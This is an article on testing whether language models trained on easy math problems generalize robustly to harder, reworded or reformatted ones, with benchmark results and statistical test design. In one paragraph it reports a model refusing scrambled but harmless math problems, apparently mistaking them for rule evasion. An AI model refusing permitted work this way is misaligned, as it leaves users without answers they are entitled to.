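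Each problem comes in three forms. The text form describes the steps in ordinary English. The graph form lists each step's duration and the steps it leads to, then asks for the longest path from start to end. The code form gives a Python function that finds the longest path and asks what it returns for a particular input. In every form, the answer is 35, found by adding up the times along each path and taking the largest total.

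In the easy-to-hard experiment, the researchers measured a problem's complexity by counting the points and links in its graph. They trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or lower, then tested them on more complex problems in the same form. Three of the four training methods raised scores on the hard problems, but fine-tuning on answers without reasoning did not.

The results across forms come from a separate experiment, which trained models on 1,364 problems of every complexity in one form and tested them on 225 problems in each form. Models improved a lot in the form they had trained on, but usually gained little or got worse in the others. Training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with text. One text problem, about buying headphones, has steps of 15, 15, 10, 1 and 3 minutes. The second and third can overlap, so the right answer is 34 minutes, but a model trained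 on graphs added all five steps and answered 44.

Nobody trained a model on simple graphs and tested it on complex text problems, which would have tested both kinds of transfer at once. But if training on the full range of complexity doesn't carry over to a new format, training on only the easy part probably won't either.

The researchers used McNemar's test to decide which changes in score were significant. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. Suppose training gives a model a net gain of 19 correct answers on 225 questions. The p-value is about 0.02 if the model gained 40 correct answers and lost 21, but about 0.07 if it gained 60 and lost 41.

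The Qwen results include 72 comparisons across forms (three model sizes, four training methods and six pairs of forms). At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make three or four of them significant, so a few positive results are not evidence of transfer. With only 225 questions, the tests could also miss a small amount of transfer.

### A curriculum that helps

Training on graphs first and then on text worked much better than training on graphs alone. With reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 78.2% on text problems after 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on text, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on text alone. Training on text first and then on graphs gave only 43.1%. Training for 40 steps on code and then 40 on text gave 38.2%, which is worse than 40 steps on text alone (53.8%).

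The researchers also tested these models on a version of the text problems in African American Vernacular English, which none of the models had trained on.

| Model and training | Standard English | Dialect | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, text only | 69.8% | 50.7% | 19.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, graphs then text | 78.2% | 57.3% | 20.9 |
| Olmo 7B, text only | 61.3% | 43.1% | 18.2 |
| Olmo 7B, graphs then text | 63.1% | 56.9% | 6.2 |
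| GPT-4o, no extra training | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 |

The curriculum cut Olmo's drop in score from standard English to the dialect by two thirds. It raised both of Qwen's scores but left the drop about the same, so it did not make Qwen more robust to dialect. The paper's description of the curriculum as more robust to variation therefore fits Olmo but not Qwen. The Qwen model and GPT-4o have identical scores in standard English but are 15 points apart in the dialect, a difference that a test in standard English alone would not reveal.

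Practice on graphs makes later practice on text, the target form, more effective, but the curriculum also needs text problems to train on.

### What each change keeps fixed

Robustness benchmarks test models on altered problems, and some alterations make the problems harder. A lower score on a harder version doesn't prove that a model is fragile, because a perfectly robust model would also do worse on it.

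| What changes | Correct answer | Required method | Is the new version harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or dialect | Same | Same | Rarely, unless it is ambiguous |
| Names of variables or objects | Same | Same | Rarely, though misleading names need more care |
| Form (text, graph or code) | Same | Same | Possibly, since some forms are harder to read |
| Added irrelevant sentences | Same | Same, after ignoring them | Somewhat, and more as they pile up |
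| Scrambled text | Same | Same, after decoding | Yes, by the work of decoding |
| Numbers | Usually different | Usually the same | Often, if the numbers are less convenient |
| Setting, with the same outline of a proof | Different | Similar | Often |
| Direction of reasoning | Different | Different | Sometimes harder, sometimes easier |
| Added contradictory premise | Becomes "no solution" | Different | It tests another skill |

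Rewording and renaming are the cleanest tests of whether a model is robust to changes that preserve meaning. For the other tests, an experimenter needs some way to tell whether a model failed because it is fragile or because the task is difficult.

An easy-to-hard test can account for any difficulty added by rewriting if the easy-trained and hard-trained models get the same rewritten questions. Suppose rewriting lowers the easy-trained model's score from 58% to 50% and the hard-trained model's from 60% to 57%. Any added difficulty affects both models, so the extra 5 points lost by the easy-trained model are a better measure of how much easy training reduces robustness than its full 8-point drop. The benchmarks below test ordinary models, most of which have trained on problems of every difficulty, so their results show how fragile such models are but not whether easy training makes models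 more fragile.

### New names and new settings for Putnam problems

The Putnam is a difficult mathematics competition for university students in North America. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, made five new versions of each of its 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024. Four only rename the variables, using descriptive names, unrelated words, misleading words or random strings. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, for example, the misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea". The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the outline of the proof. The table shows accuracy for five of the 18 models they tested.

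| Model | Original | Misleading names | Random strings | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 38.5% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

The four stronger models scored 1 to 6 points lower with unhelpful names and 12 to 15 points lower in a new setting. Hao and colleagues conclude that strong models' main remaining weakness is difficulty applying a proof plan in a changed setting.

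Added difficulty explains much of that result. In the original buoy problem, the best ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5. In the new setting, the best ratio is the root of a cubic equation and has no such simple form. Hao and colleagues had another language model compare each original problem with its new setting, without access to any model's scores. It judged the new setting equally difficult in 537 pairs, harder in 487 and easier in 27.

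Over all the problems, the new settings lowered the 18 models' average accuracy by about 10 points, or 35% of the original score. On the 537 pairs that a language model judged equally difficult, accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a drop of 3.4 points, or 16% of the original score. The most harmful kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the same problems. New settings therefore still lowered accuracy more than new names did, but only slightly, and the language model's judgment of difficulty isn't precise enough to support a strong conclusion from the remaining difference.

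DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is newer than the other 18 models, also lost accuracy when Hao and colleagues tested it on a sample of 100 of these problems. On the 76 problems with a valid answer to both versions, a new setting lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 32.9%. Using random strings as names lowered it from 58.8% to 47.1%. The researchers didn't repeat the difficulty check on this sample.

### Telling fragility from chance

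Hao and colleagues also take the problems each model solved in their original form and count how many it missed in a new version. Pooled over the 18 models, the share missed is 34% for renaming and 57% for new settings.

These numbers may overstate the effect of renaming, because each model had only one attempt at each version. A model that solves a problem half the time will fail half of its second attempts even if the problem is unchanged. Renaming lowered average accuracy by only a few points, so the models must have offset most of their losses by solving renamed problems that they had failed in the original form.

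An experimenter can run the original problems twice and count how many answers go from right to wrong without a rewrite. Only losses beyond that number are due to the rewrite. Reporting gains alongside losses also helps. When the setting changed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 24 problems it had solved before and solved 6 it had failed before, a difference that would be very unlikely if the change had no effect (p = 0.0014).

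### Olympiad problems, distractions and scrambled text

The drops are smaller on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. Experts, sometimes with help from language models, altered each problem to make memorized answers less useful. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested five models from that year on the original and altered problems, averaging the results of eight attempts at each.

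| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

(The text of the paper mentions a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, but the largest gap in its published results for that model is 6.3 points, in combinatorics.)

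The alterations include new wording, names, numbers and goals, and added irrelevant information. One problem often has several of these changes. Some make a problem harder and others may make it easier. Grok 4 improved from 78.3% to 80.9% on number theory. A small overall drop could therefore mean the models are robust, or that gains on some problems offset losses on others. Luong and colleagues don't break the results down by type of change.

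Irrelevant sentences are easier to study because an experimenter can keep adding them. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this with the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They might, for example, add "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a problem about the profit from renovating a house. Adding one irrelevant sentence without numbers did little harm to most models' accuracy. The table shows the results for sentences with numbers.

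| Model | Original | One added sentence | Twice as many added as original |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are about 2 points apart on the original problems and 25 points apart at the highest dose. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to unclear problems, though. The added sentences come from other GSM8K problems, and a sentence about buying or selling can easily look like part of the story. With many such sentences, even a careful reader might be unsure what to count. Future work should check that people still agree on the answer at each dose.

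On the much harder AIME 2025 competition, o3's score fell from 88.7% to 80.7% at the highest dose. The scores imply five attempts at each of 30 problems, so correct attempts fell from 133 to 121, and a few problems could account for the drop.

The researchers also deleted the final question from GSM8K problems, and models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. The researchers see this as a sign of memorization or pattern matching. But a person could often guess the missing question too, as in a story about renovating a house for sale.

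Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on 13 stranger changes to AIME problems, such as reversing every word or writing the text back and forth across a grid. A person could undo each change with pen and paper, and for most of them the prompt explained how to decode the text. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

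Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal still fails someone who needs an answer, but it isn't evidence of weak mathematical ability, so a report should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Decoding the text is a separate task that uses some of the 32,000 tokens each model had for its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics is identical, so the difference comes from reading the grid or running out of tokens. Asking the model only to decode the text would show how much of the drop is due to reading errors.

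Golikov and colleagues also tested models without changing the problem itself. They asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. A model's own previous work can therefore make it less reliable on a problem it would otherwise solve, which matters for long tasks.

### Reversing the question

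Another way to change a problem is to swap its answer with one of the given numbers. "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each. How many pencils are there?" becomes "Some boxes hold 12 pencils each, and there are 36 pencils in total. How many boxes are there?" *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this by hiding one number in a problem, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number.

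The effect varied widely. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% on MATH-500. Gemma3-12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on AIME 2025, and the weakest Llama model rose from 0% to 13.2%. Reversal probably made many of those problems easier, because a number hidden in the problem may be small enough to guess, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

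The method of checking the new problems also favors easy ones. Zhao and colleagues kept a reversed problem only if another language model found the hidden number. This removes faulty problems, but also any that were too hard for that model. Reversal is therefore a poor measure of how much robustness a model lacks, unless the original and reversed problems are equally hard.

Reversing the question is more useful for finding memorized answers. A model that has memorized the original answer and gives it to the reversed question will be wrong, so the reversed problem is a conflict item. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the original answer.

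They also compared results problem by problem, which showed patterns that average scores would hide. On MATH-500, some models solved quite different sets of problems before and after reversal, even though their scores were similar. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems, so these failures are unlikely to be random.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, entrants predict whether a model that answered a problem correctly will still do so when the problem is rewritten. The entry by Ishraq and colleagues produced the earlier finding that correct answers to difficult problems were less robust in one collection and more robust in another.

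The organizers test seven kinds of rewrite on problems that a model solves every time in their original form. As before, an answer counts as "robust" if the largest drop in accuracy is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if the drop is at least 0.25.

Taking the largest of seven drops is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it needs many attempts per rewrite. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% under all seven kinds of rewrite. With eight attempts at each, it would be labeled "robust" only about 6% of the time, because a single mistake is a drop of 0.125, and "spurious" about 34% of the time. With 64 attempts at each, it would be labeled "robust" about 75% of the time and almost never "spurious".

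Ishraq and colleagues defined an easier problem as one on which a reference model would need shorter reasoning. They trained linear probes to predict the length of that reasoning from a model's activations, using 497 olympiad problems with no robustness labels. Ranking problems by predicted length gave the earlier figures of 0.88 on competition problems and 0.35 on MATH.

Both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the competition problems runs from 0.71 to 1.00. Several of the 34 cases share a problem, and some problems differ only in one number. The researchers also used these cases to decide that easier should mean more robust, so the cases aren't an independent test of that idea. On the competition's hidden cases, the probe got 10 of 14 right in one track and 14 of 21 in the other, while a fixed guess for each model got 9 and 12. The MATH figure comes from 137 cases for a single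 model, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.45.

In all 20 pairs where two of the four open models had a label on the same competition problem, the labels agreed. This suggests that the label depends mostly on the problem and on what the organizers did to it, so we may learn little about the models from the labels.

Most of the competition labels depend on the inserted contradictory premise mentioned earlier. In a separate test, one 7-billion-parameter model detected such a contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Another model reached its output limit in 79% of its attempts. These are weaknesses in checking premises, and a model could have them and still answer every reworded problem correctly.

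### Missing an easier problem after solving a harder one

A model can solve a hard problem and still fail an easier one contained in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024) by pairing hard questions with easier ones and measuring how often a model that solved the hard question also solved the easy one. GPT-4 did best, at 92.2%, so it missed the easy question in about one of every 13 pairs where it had solved the hard one.

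In the same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*) that the larger models of the time made errors even on questions that people find easy, so users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

Recent leading models make fewer such errors but haven't eliminated them. In the experiments with irrelevant sentences, o3 got 88.7% of the unaltered AIME 2025 problems right but missed 2.6% of GSM8K. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86.7% of the AIME problems right and missed 2.8% of GSM8K. Some of those misses are probably correct answers marked wrong, because GSM8K's answer key is known to contain errors.

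In Zhao and colleagues' results on the original problems, Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-4B on both AIME sets but lower on GSM8K, at 84.1% against 92.0%. A limit on output length or a fault in extracting the larger model's answers seems a more likely cause than weaker grade-school arithmetic. Someone should check the failed outputs before calling the model unreliable.

Training can also make models fail on easier questions. As noted earlier, models trained on hard problems began to forget easy ones, and transfer from the hardest difficulty bins to the easiest was limited. Someone who trains a model on easy examples should therefore also test it on new easy questions. Most easy-to-hard studies leave that test out of their headline result.

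Overall scores on two benchmarks are weaker evidence than paired easy and hard versions of the same problem, because the scores don't show whether a model that missed an easy problem solved its harder version. Pairs are simple to make when the tasks are generated. An experimenter can use the first five steps of a ten-step arithmetic problem as the easy version, then count how often the model solves the ten-step problem but fails the five-step one.

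Some failures will be slips rather than gaps in the model's method. A model that carries out each step correctly 99% of the time gets a five-step problem right 95% of the time, so it would miss about one easy problem in 20 even with a completely general method. Repeated attempts help to distinguish the two. A model that fails an easy problem once in 20 attempts has slipped, while one that fails it most of the time but regularly solves the longer version has a gap in its method.

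### Whether more capable models resist attack better

On fixed sets of changes, more capable models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy. This is clear when irrelevant sentences are added, and when text is scrambled if refusals are excluded. But capability on ordinary questions doesn't reliably predict robustness, as the 25-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows.

These tests don't properly measure adversarial robustness, because nobody searched for the change that would most damage a particular model. An attacker can do at least as much damage as the worst change on a fixed list, and perhaps much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average loss of 8% already understates the worst case, since the model scored 65% on one kind of grid. The results therefore don't show whether more capable models are also more robust against a determined attacker.

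A claim of adversarial robustness should state what changes the attacker may make and how many attempts they get. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each rewording, an attacker who tries 20 of them will find at least one failure 64% of the time.

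## One test design that combines the controls

A full easy-to-hard test trains copies of one model in several ways and tests every copy on the same sets of questions. Each control is then a difference between two scores. The design below has five training arms and six test sets. Training on a few hundred examples takes little compute, so most of the work is in preparing the questions.

### Setting up the test

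1. State the claim, including the kind of change and the tolerance. One example is "After this model trains on easy questions, rewording the hard questions lowers its accuracy by less than 5 points." The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which government AI institutes wrote for outside evaluators, also recommends defining precisely what a test measures before running it.

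2. Fix the difficulty measure and the gap. Transfer weakens as the gap grows, as *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found, so a result for one gap doesn't cover a larger one. Check the split on the untrained model, even if experts labeled the questions. When the US standards agency NIST analyzed 22 leading models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models (NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*).

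3. Train the arms. Use the same number of examples, training steps and settings in every trained arm.

| Arm | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Z | None |
| F | Trivially simple questions in the format of the test |
| R | Easy questions with random answers |
| E | Easy questions with correct answers |
| H | Hard questions with correct answers |

For questions with numerical answers, arm R can shuffle the correct answers among the questions. In reinforcement learning, it can reward attempts by coin toss. If the answers aren't multiple-choice, the test should also sample the untrained model many times per question to see which hard questions it could already solve.

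4. Prepare six test sets, none of which shares a question with the training data:
   - original hard questions from the benchmark
   - fresh hard questions
   - a rewording of each original hard question
   - the original hard questions in another format, such as code instead of text
   - conflict items, each with a matched partner on which the shortcut gives the right answer
   - new easy questions

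5. Give every copy every test set, with the same prompts, output limit and grading, and save each answer.

### What each comparison estimates

Write E(fresh) for the easy-trained score on the fresh hard questions, and name the other scores in the same way.

| Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| E(original) − Z(original) | Total gain from easy training |
| H(original) − E(original) | What easy training loses compared with hard training |
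| E(original) − F(original) | Gain that depends on the content of the easy questions |
| E(original) − R(original) | Gain that depends on correct answers |
| E(original) − E(fresh) | Help from memorized questions, plus any difference in difficulty |
| E(fresh) − Z(fresh) | Gain from easy training without memorized answers |
| E(original) − E(reworded) | Sensitivity to wording |
| E(original) − E(other format) | Dependence on the format |
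| E(partners) − E(conflict) | Share of questions on which the model follows the shortcut |
| E(easy) − Z(easy) | Gain or damage on easy questions |

To find how much of a drop from rewriting is due to *easy* training, subtract the hard-trained model's drop on the same questions.

Fine-tuning on random answers, as in arm R, can damage a model. If R scores below Z, E − R exaggerates the value of correct answers.

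### Two models with the same headline score

Suppose an experimenter tests two models, A and B, with 500 questions in each hard set. This example uses invented scores and, for brevity, covers only three arms and three test sets.

| Model and training | Original hard | Fresh hard | Reworded hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrained | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| A, easy-trained | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| A, hard-trained | 60% | 59% | 59% |
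| B, untrained | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| B, easy-trained | 58% | 46% | 38% |
| B, hard-trained | 60% | 47% | 39% |

On the original questions, both models have a Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) of (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 80%, so a study that tested only those questions would report the same result for each.

The other columns separate them:

| Easy-trained model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| SGR on original questions | 80% | 80% |
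| Drop on fresh questions | 1 point | 12 points |
| Drop on reworded questions | 1 point | 20 points |
| Gain from easy training, original questions | 8 points | 8 points |
| Gain from easy training, fresh questions | 8 points | 1 point |

Training on easy tasks gave model B almost no gain on questions it could not have memorized. Memorized answers are a more likely explanation for its 12-point drop on these fresh questions than greater difficulty, because model A lost only 1 point on them.

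B scores 8 points lower on reworded questions than on fresh ones, so memorization probably isn't its only problem. The fresh questions are written in the benchmark's usual style, which B also seems to depend on. Rewording the fresh questions too would test this directly.

The easy-trained copy of B loses 20 points on reworded questions and the hard-trained copy loses 21, so switching to hard training data wouldn't make B more robust. Even the untrained copy loses 13 points.

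The margins of error matter as well. Suppose rewording the questions changes whether A's answer is right on 15% of them. The 95% confidence interval for A's drop is then −2.4 to 4.4 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. If rewording changes whether B's answer is right on 26% of the questions, the interval for B's drop is about 16 to 24 points.

Comparing accuracy on the fresh and original questions is less precise because the two sets aren't paired. The interval for A's drop on the fresh questions is about −5 to 7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that A's accuracy stays within 5 points of its original level. Adding more fresh questions won't fix this, because the 500 originals alone contribute a margin of ±4.3 points. It is better to report E(fresh) itself, along with the gain from training as measured on the fresh questions, since that gain compares answers to the same questions.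 By the usual rule of thumb, it is 8 ± 4.3 points for A and 1 ± 4.4 for B.

### How many questions the test needs

For a paired comparison, the number of questions n depends on the drop to detect, d, and on the share of questions whose outcome changes, q:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real drop of size d, at 80%. On each question the score changes by −1, 0 or +1, so the variance of the change is close to q. The formula is Miller's sample-size formula for one answer per question.

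If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, 15% of questions change outcome and accuracy drops 5 points. Detecting that drop requires n = 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 questions.

| Goal | Share that changes | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point drop | 15% | 470 |
| Detect a 5-point drop | 30% | 940 |
| Detect a 20-point drop | 26% | 51 |
| Show that a drop is under 5 points, if there is no true drop | 15% | 470 |
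| Show that a drop is under 5 points, if the true drop is 1 point | 15% | 740 |
| Detect a 5-point drop from 58% on unpaired questions | | 1,550 in each set |

It takes only about 50 questions to expose model B's weakness to rewording, but more than 700 to have a good chance of showing that a model like A is robust. A small study that finds no significant drop has usually not shown that accuracy holds.

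Averaging several answers to each question can make up for a shortage of questions. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Lowering the model's sampling temperature to make its answers more repeatable is not a substitute, because it changes the model's behavior. In another of Miller's examples, it triples the variance from the choice of questions.

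It also helps to check the test on cases where the expected result is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, where the researchers know there is an effect. Here, the null test could run the original questions twice, and a positive control could delete a number that the solution needs. If accuracy doesn't fall when the number is missing, something is wrong with the questions or the grading.

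### Several versions of one problem

Writing five rewordings of each question doesn't provide five times as much information, because a model that fails one version will often fail the others. If each problem has m versions and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of grade-school problems from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the target score only 51% of the time.

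The correlation in Qiu's data was about 0.74. If the changes from rewording were that strongly correlated, 94 problems with five rewordings each would make 470 items but provide only as much information as about 119 independent ones. The sample size should therefore be the number of original problems. Extra rewordings are still useful for finding a model's weak points.

The usual remedy is to calculate intervals by resampling whole problems, each with all its versions. This works only with enough problems. In Qiu's tests, such intervals contained the target 97% of the time with 50 templates but 85% with 10.

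Training data can also leak into the test through shared sources. GSM-Symbolic's three difficulty levels use the same 100 original questions. Qiu used a small group of templates to estimate the correlation and the rest to check predictions. At first, Qiu made this split separately at each level, and most of the original questions behind the small group also appeared in the rest. Training on the easy level and testing on the hard level would create the same problem. Assigning each *original question*, with all its easy and hard versions, to either training or testing solves it.

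### Training runs, prompts and graders

Each trained arm needs several runs with different random seeds. Five runs of each of the four trained arms, plus the untrained model, make 21 models to test. If each model answers every question once, six test sets of 500 questions each produce 63,000 answers.

Repeated runs don't replace a large test set. As Wang points out, scores from different runs on the same questions don't measure how much the result depends on which questions the test includes. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and the standard error from the choice of questions is 2.2 points, the combined standard error is 3.7 points with one run and 2.6 with five, and no number of runs can get it below 2.2.

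Prompt wording adds an error that neither more questions nor more runs will reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that average accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions. That 1.4-point range is more than half the 2-point gap between easy and hard training in the example. An experimenter should use several wordings and give every arm the same ones.

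In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark where language models judged the answers, differences between the judges were the largest source of variance. Grading with a program that checks for an exact answer avoids this problem. If a model has to grade, the experimenter should use more than one and check a sample of the grades by hand.

### Several comparisons at once

The full design allows dozens of comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly. Among six real models of similar ability, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons and 3 did afterward.

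Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and testing each against a less strict threshold than the last. With five comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two pass. The third fails because 0.020 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so the last two don't count as significant either. The free library from Chandrahas does this calculation and can also resample whole problems.

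A claim that accuracy holds under *every* change needs no correction for false positives, because all the tests must succeed, but this requirement also makes the claim harder to establish. If a model is unaffected by three changes and the tests are independent with 80% power each, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%.

With five comparisons and the strictest threshold, 0.01, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 700 paired questions instead of 470. An 80% chance of success on all three changes also requires about 700.

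### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording the plan before collecting results. For this test, the plan should include:

- the claim and its tolerance
- the difficulty measure and the gap
- the arms, test sets, sample sizes and number of runs
- three to five main comparisons
- the rules for removing bad questions and for counting refusals and answers that reach the output limit
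- the result that would count against the claim

Experimenters can still explore the remaining comparisons, as long as they label them exploratory.

A preregistered test can still be too small to detect a real effect. Ishraq and colleagues preregistered most of their tests, but report that most of their tests had only a 14% to 53% chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. Their negative results are therefore weak evidence against such effects.

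Experimenters also need separate questions for adjusting prompts. As a rule of thumb, the International Network's guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test. For a benchmark with 600 hard questions, that leaves at most 180 for the final test, too few to detect a 5-point drop. It makes more sense to set aside enough questions for the final test first, then use the rest for adjusting prompts.

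### Current guidance on error bars

The main official documents date from 2026. In January, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests and asked for comments by March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network's guidance, published in July, recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, using a power calculation to choose the number of questions, and running each question several times.

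NIST's statistical report from February is the most relevant to easy-to-hard claims. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions). The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from choosing the questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

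A claim that a model can solve hard problems is about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider error bars. Those error bars still cover only questions similar to the ones in the test. New formats, conflict items and a larger gap in difficulty need their own test sets.

### From results to conclusions

The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. The table below gives the strongest conclusion each pattern of results supports. "Holds" means the whole interval for the drop is below the tolerance.

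| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Easy and hard training score about the same on original questions, with no other test | Easy data was about as useful as hard data on this test |
| Easy, hard and no training all score about the same | Training made little difference, and SGR is meaningless |
| Format-only or random-answer training matches easy training | The gain didn't depend on the content or correctness of the easy examples |
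| Accuracy drops on fresh questions of equal difficulty | Memorized answers probably raised the original score |
| Accuracy holds on fresh questions but drops on reworded ones | The model generalizes to new questions in the same style but is sensitive to wording |
| Accuracy holds after rewording but drops in another format | The model is robust to rewording in the format tested |
| Accuracy is much lower on conflict items than on their partners | The model relies partly on the suspected shortcut |
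| Hard scores hold but easy scores fall after training | The model generalizes upward but has become less reliable on easy questions |
| Accuracy holds in every test | The model is robust to the changes tested, over this gap in difficulty |
| The intervals include both zero and a drop larger than the tolerance | The test was too small to decide |

Even if accuracy holds in every test, we can conclude that the model *learned* a general method from the easy examples only if the untrained model almost never succeeds at the task. No pattern in the table supports a claim about adversarial robustness.

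### A reduced version for outsiders

Someone who can only prompt a model can still run all five arms by putting the examples in the prompt. This tests whether easy examples in the prompt are enough for hard problems and whether the model's answers are robust. It can't show what easy *training* does, because the developer has probably already trained the model on many hard problems.

The original benchmark questions are of little use without access to the training data. A reasonable minimum is 500 new hard questions and one rewording of each, all tested once with no examples, once with easy examples and once with hard examples, for a total of 3,000 answers. If the questions have answer options, about 100 conflict items and their partners are worth adding.

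With fewer questions, the test can detect only larger drops. If 15% of answers change, 200 questions are enough to detect a drop of about 8 points, and 100 are enough for about 11 points.

Companies can change a model or its settings without changing its name, so all the arms should run over the same few days, in mixed order. Web access should be turned off. The report should include the dates, the exact model version and the reasoning setting. The company will have seen the questions by the end, so a later test should use new ones.

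### A checklist for published claims

When a test lacks a control, its claim may still be true, but the explanation that the control would have tested remains possible, and a reader should add it to the conclusion. For example, without fresh questions, "the model generalizes to hard problems" becomes "the model generalizes to hard problems or remembers their answers".

1. Have the researchers named the change that the model is supposed to withstand, and how large a drop they would accept?
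2. Do they give the untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained scores, or only a ratio such as SGR?
3. Does the untrained model do clearly worse on the hard questions than on the easy ones?
4. Did the easy and hard training sets have the same size and source?
5. Did the researchers use fresh questions, and did they keep every version of a problem on one side of the split?
6. Did they compare easy training with format-only examples or random answers?
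7. Did they reword the questions or change the format, and did someone check that the rewritten questions were still clear and no harder?
8. Could a model get many of the answers right from the options alone, or by another shortcut?
9. Did they test the trained model on new easy questions as well?
10. Do the error bars account for the choice of questions, the number of original problems and the differences between training runs?
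11. If they say that accuracy "holds", is the whole interval within the tolerance, or did they only fail to find a significant drop?
12. Did they choose the main comparisons before seeing the results, and how many others did they try?
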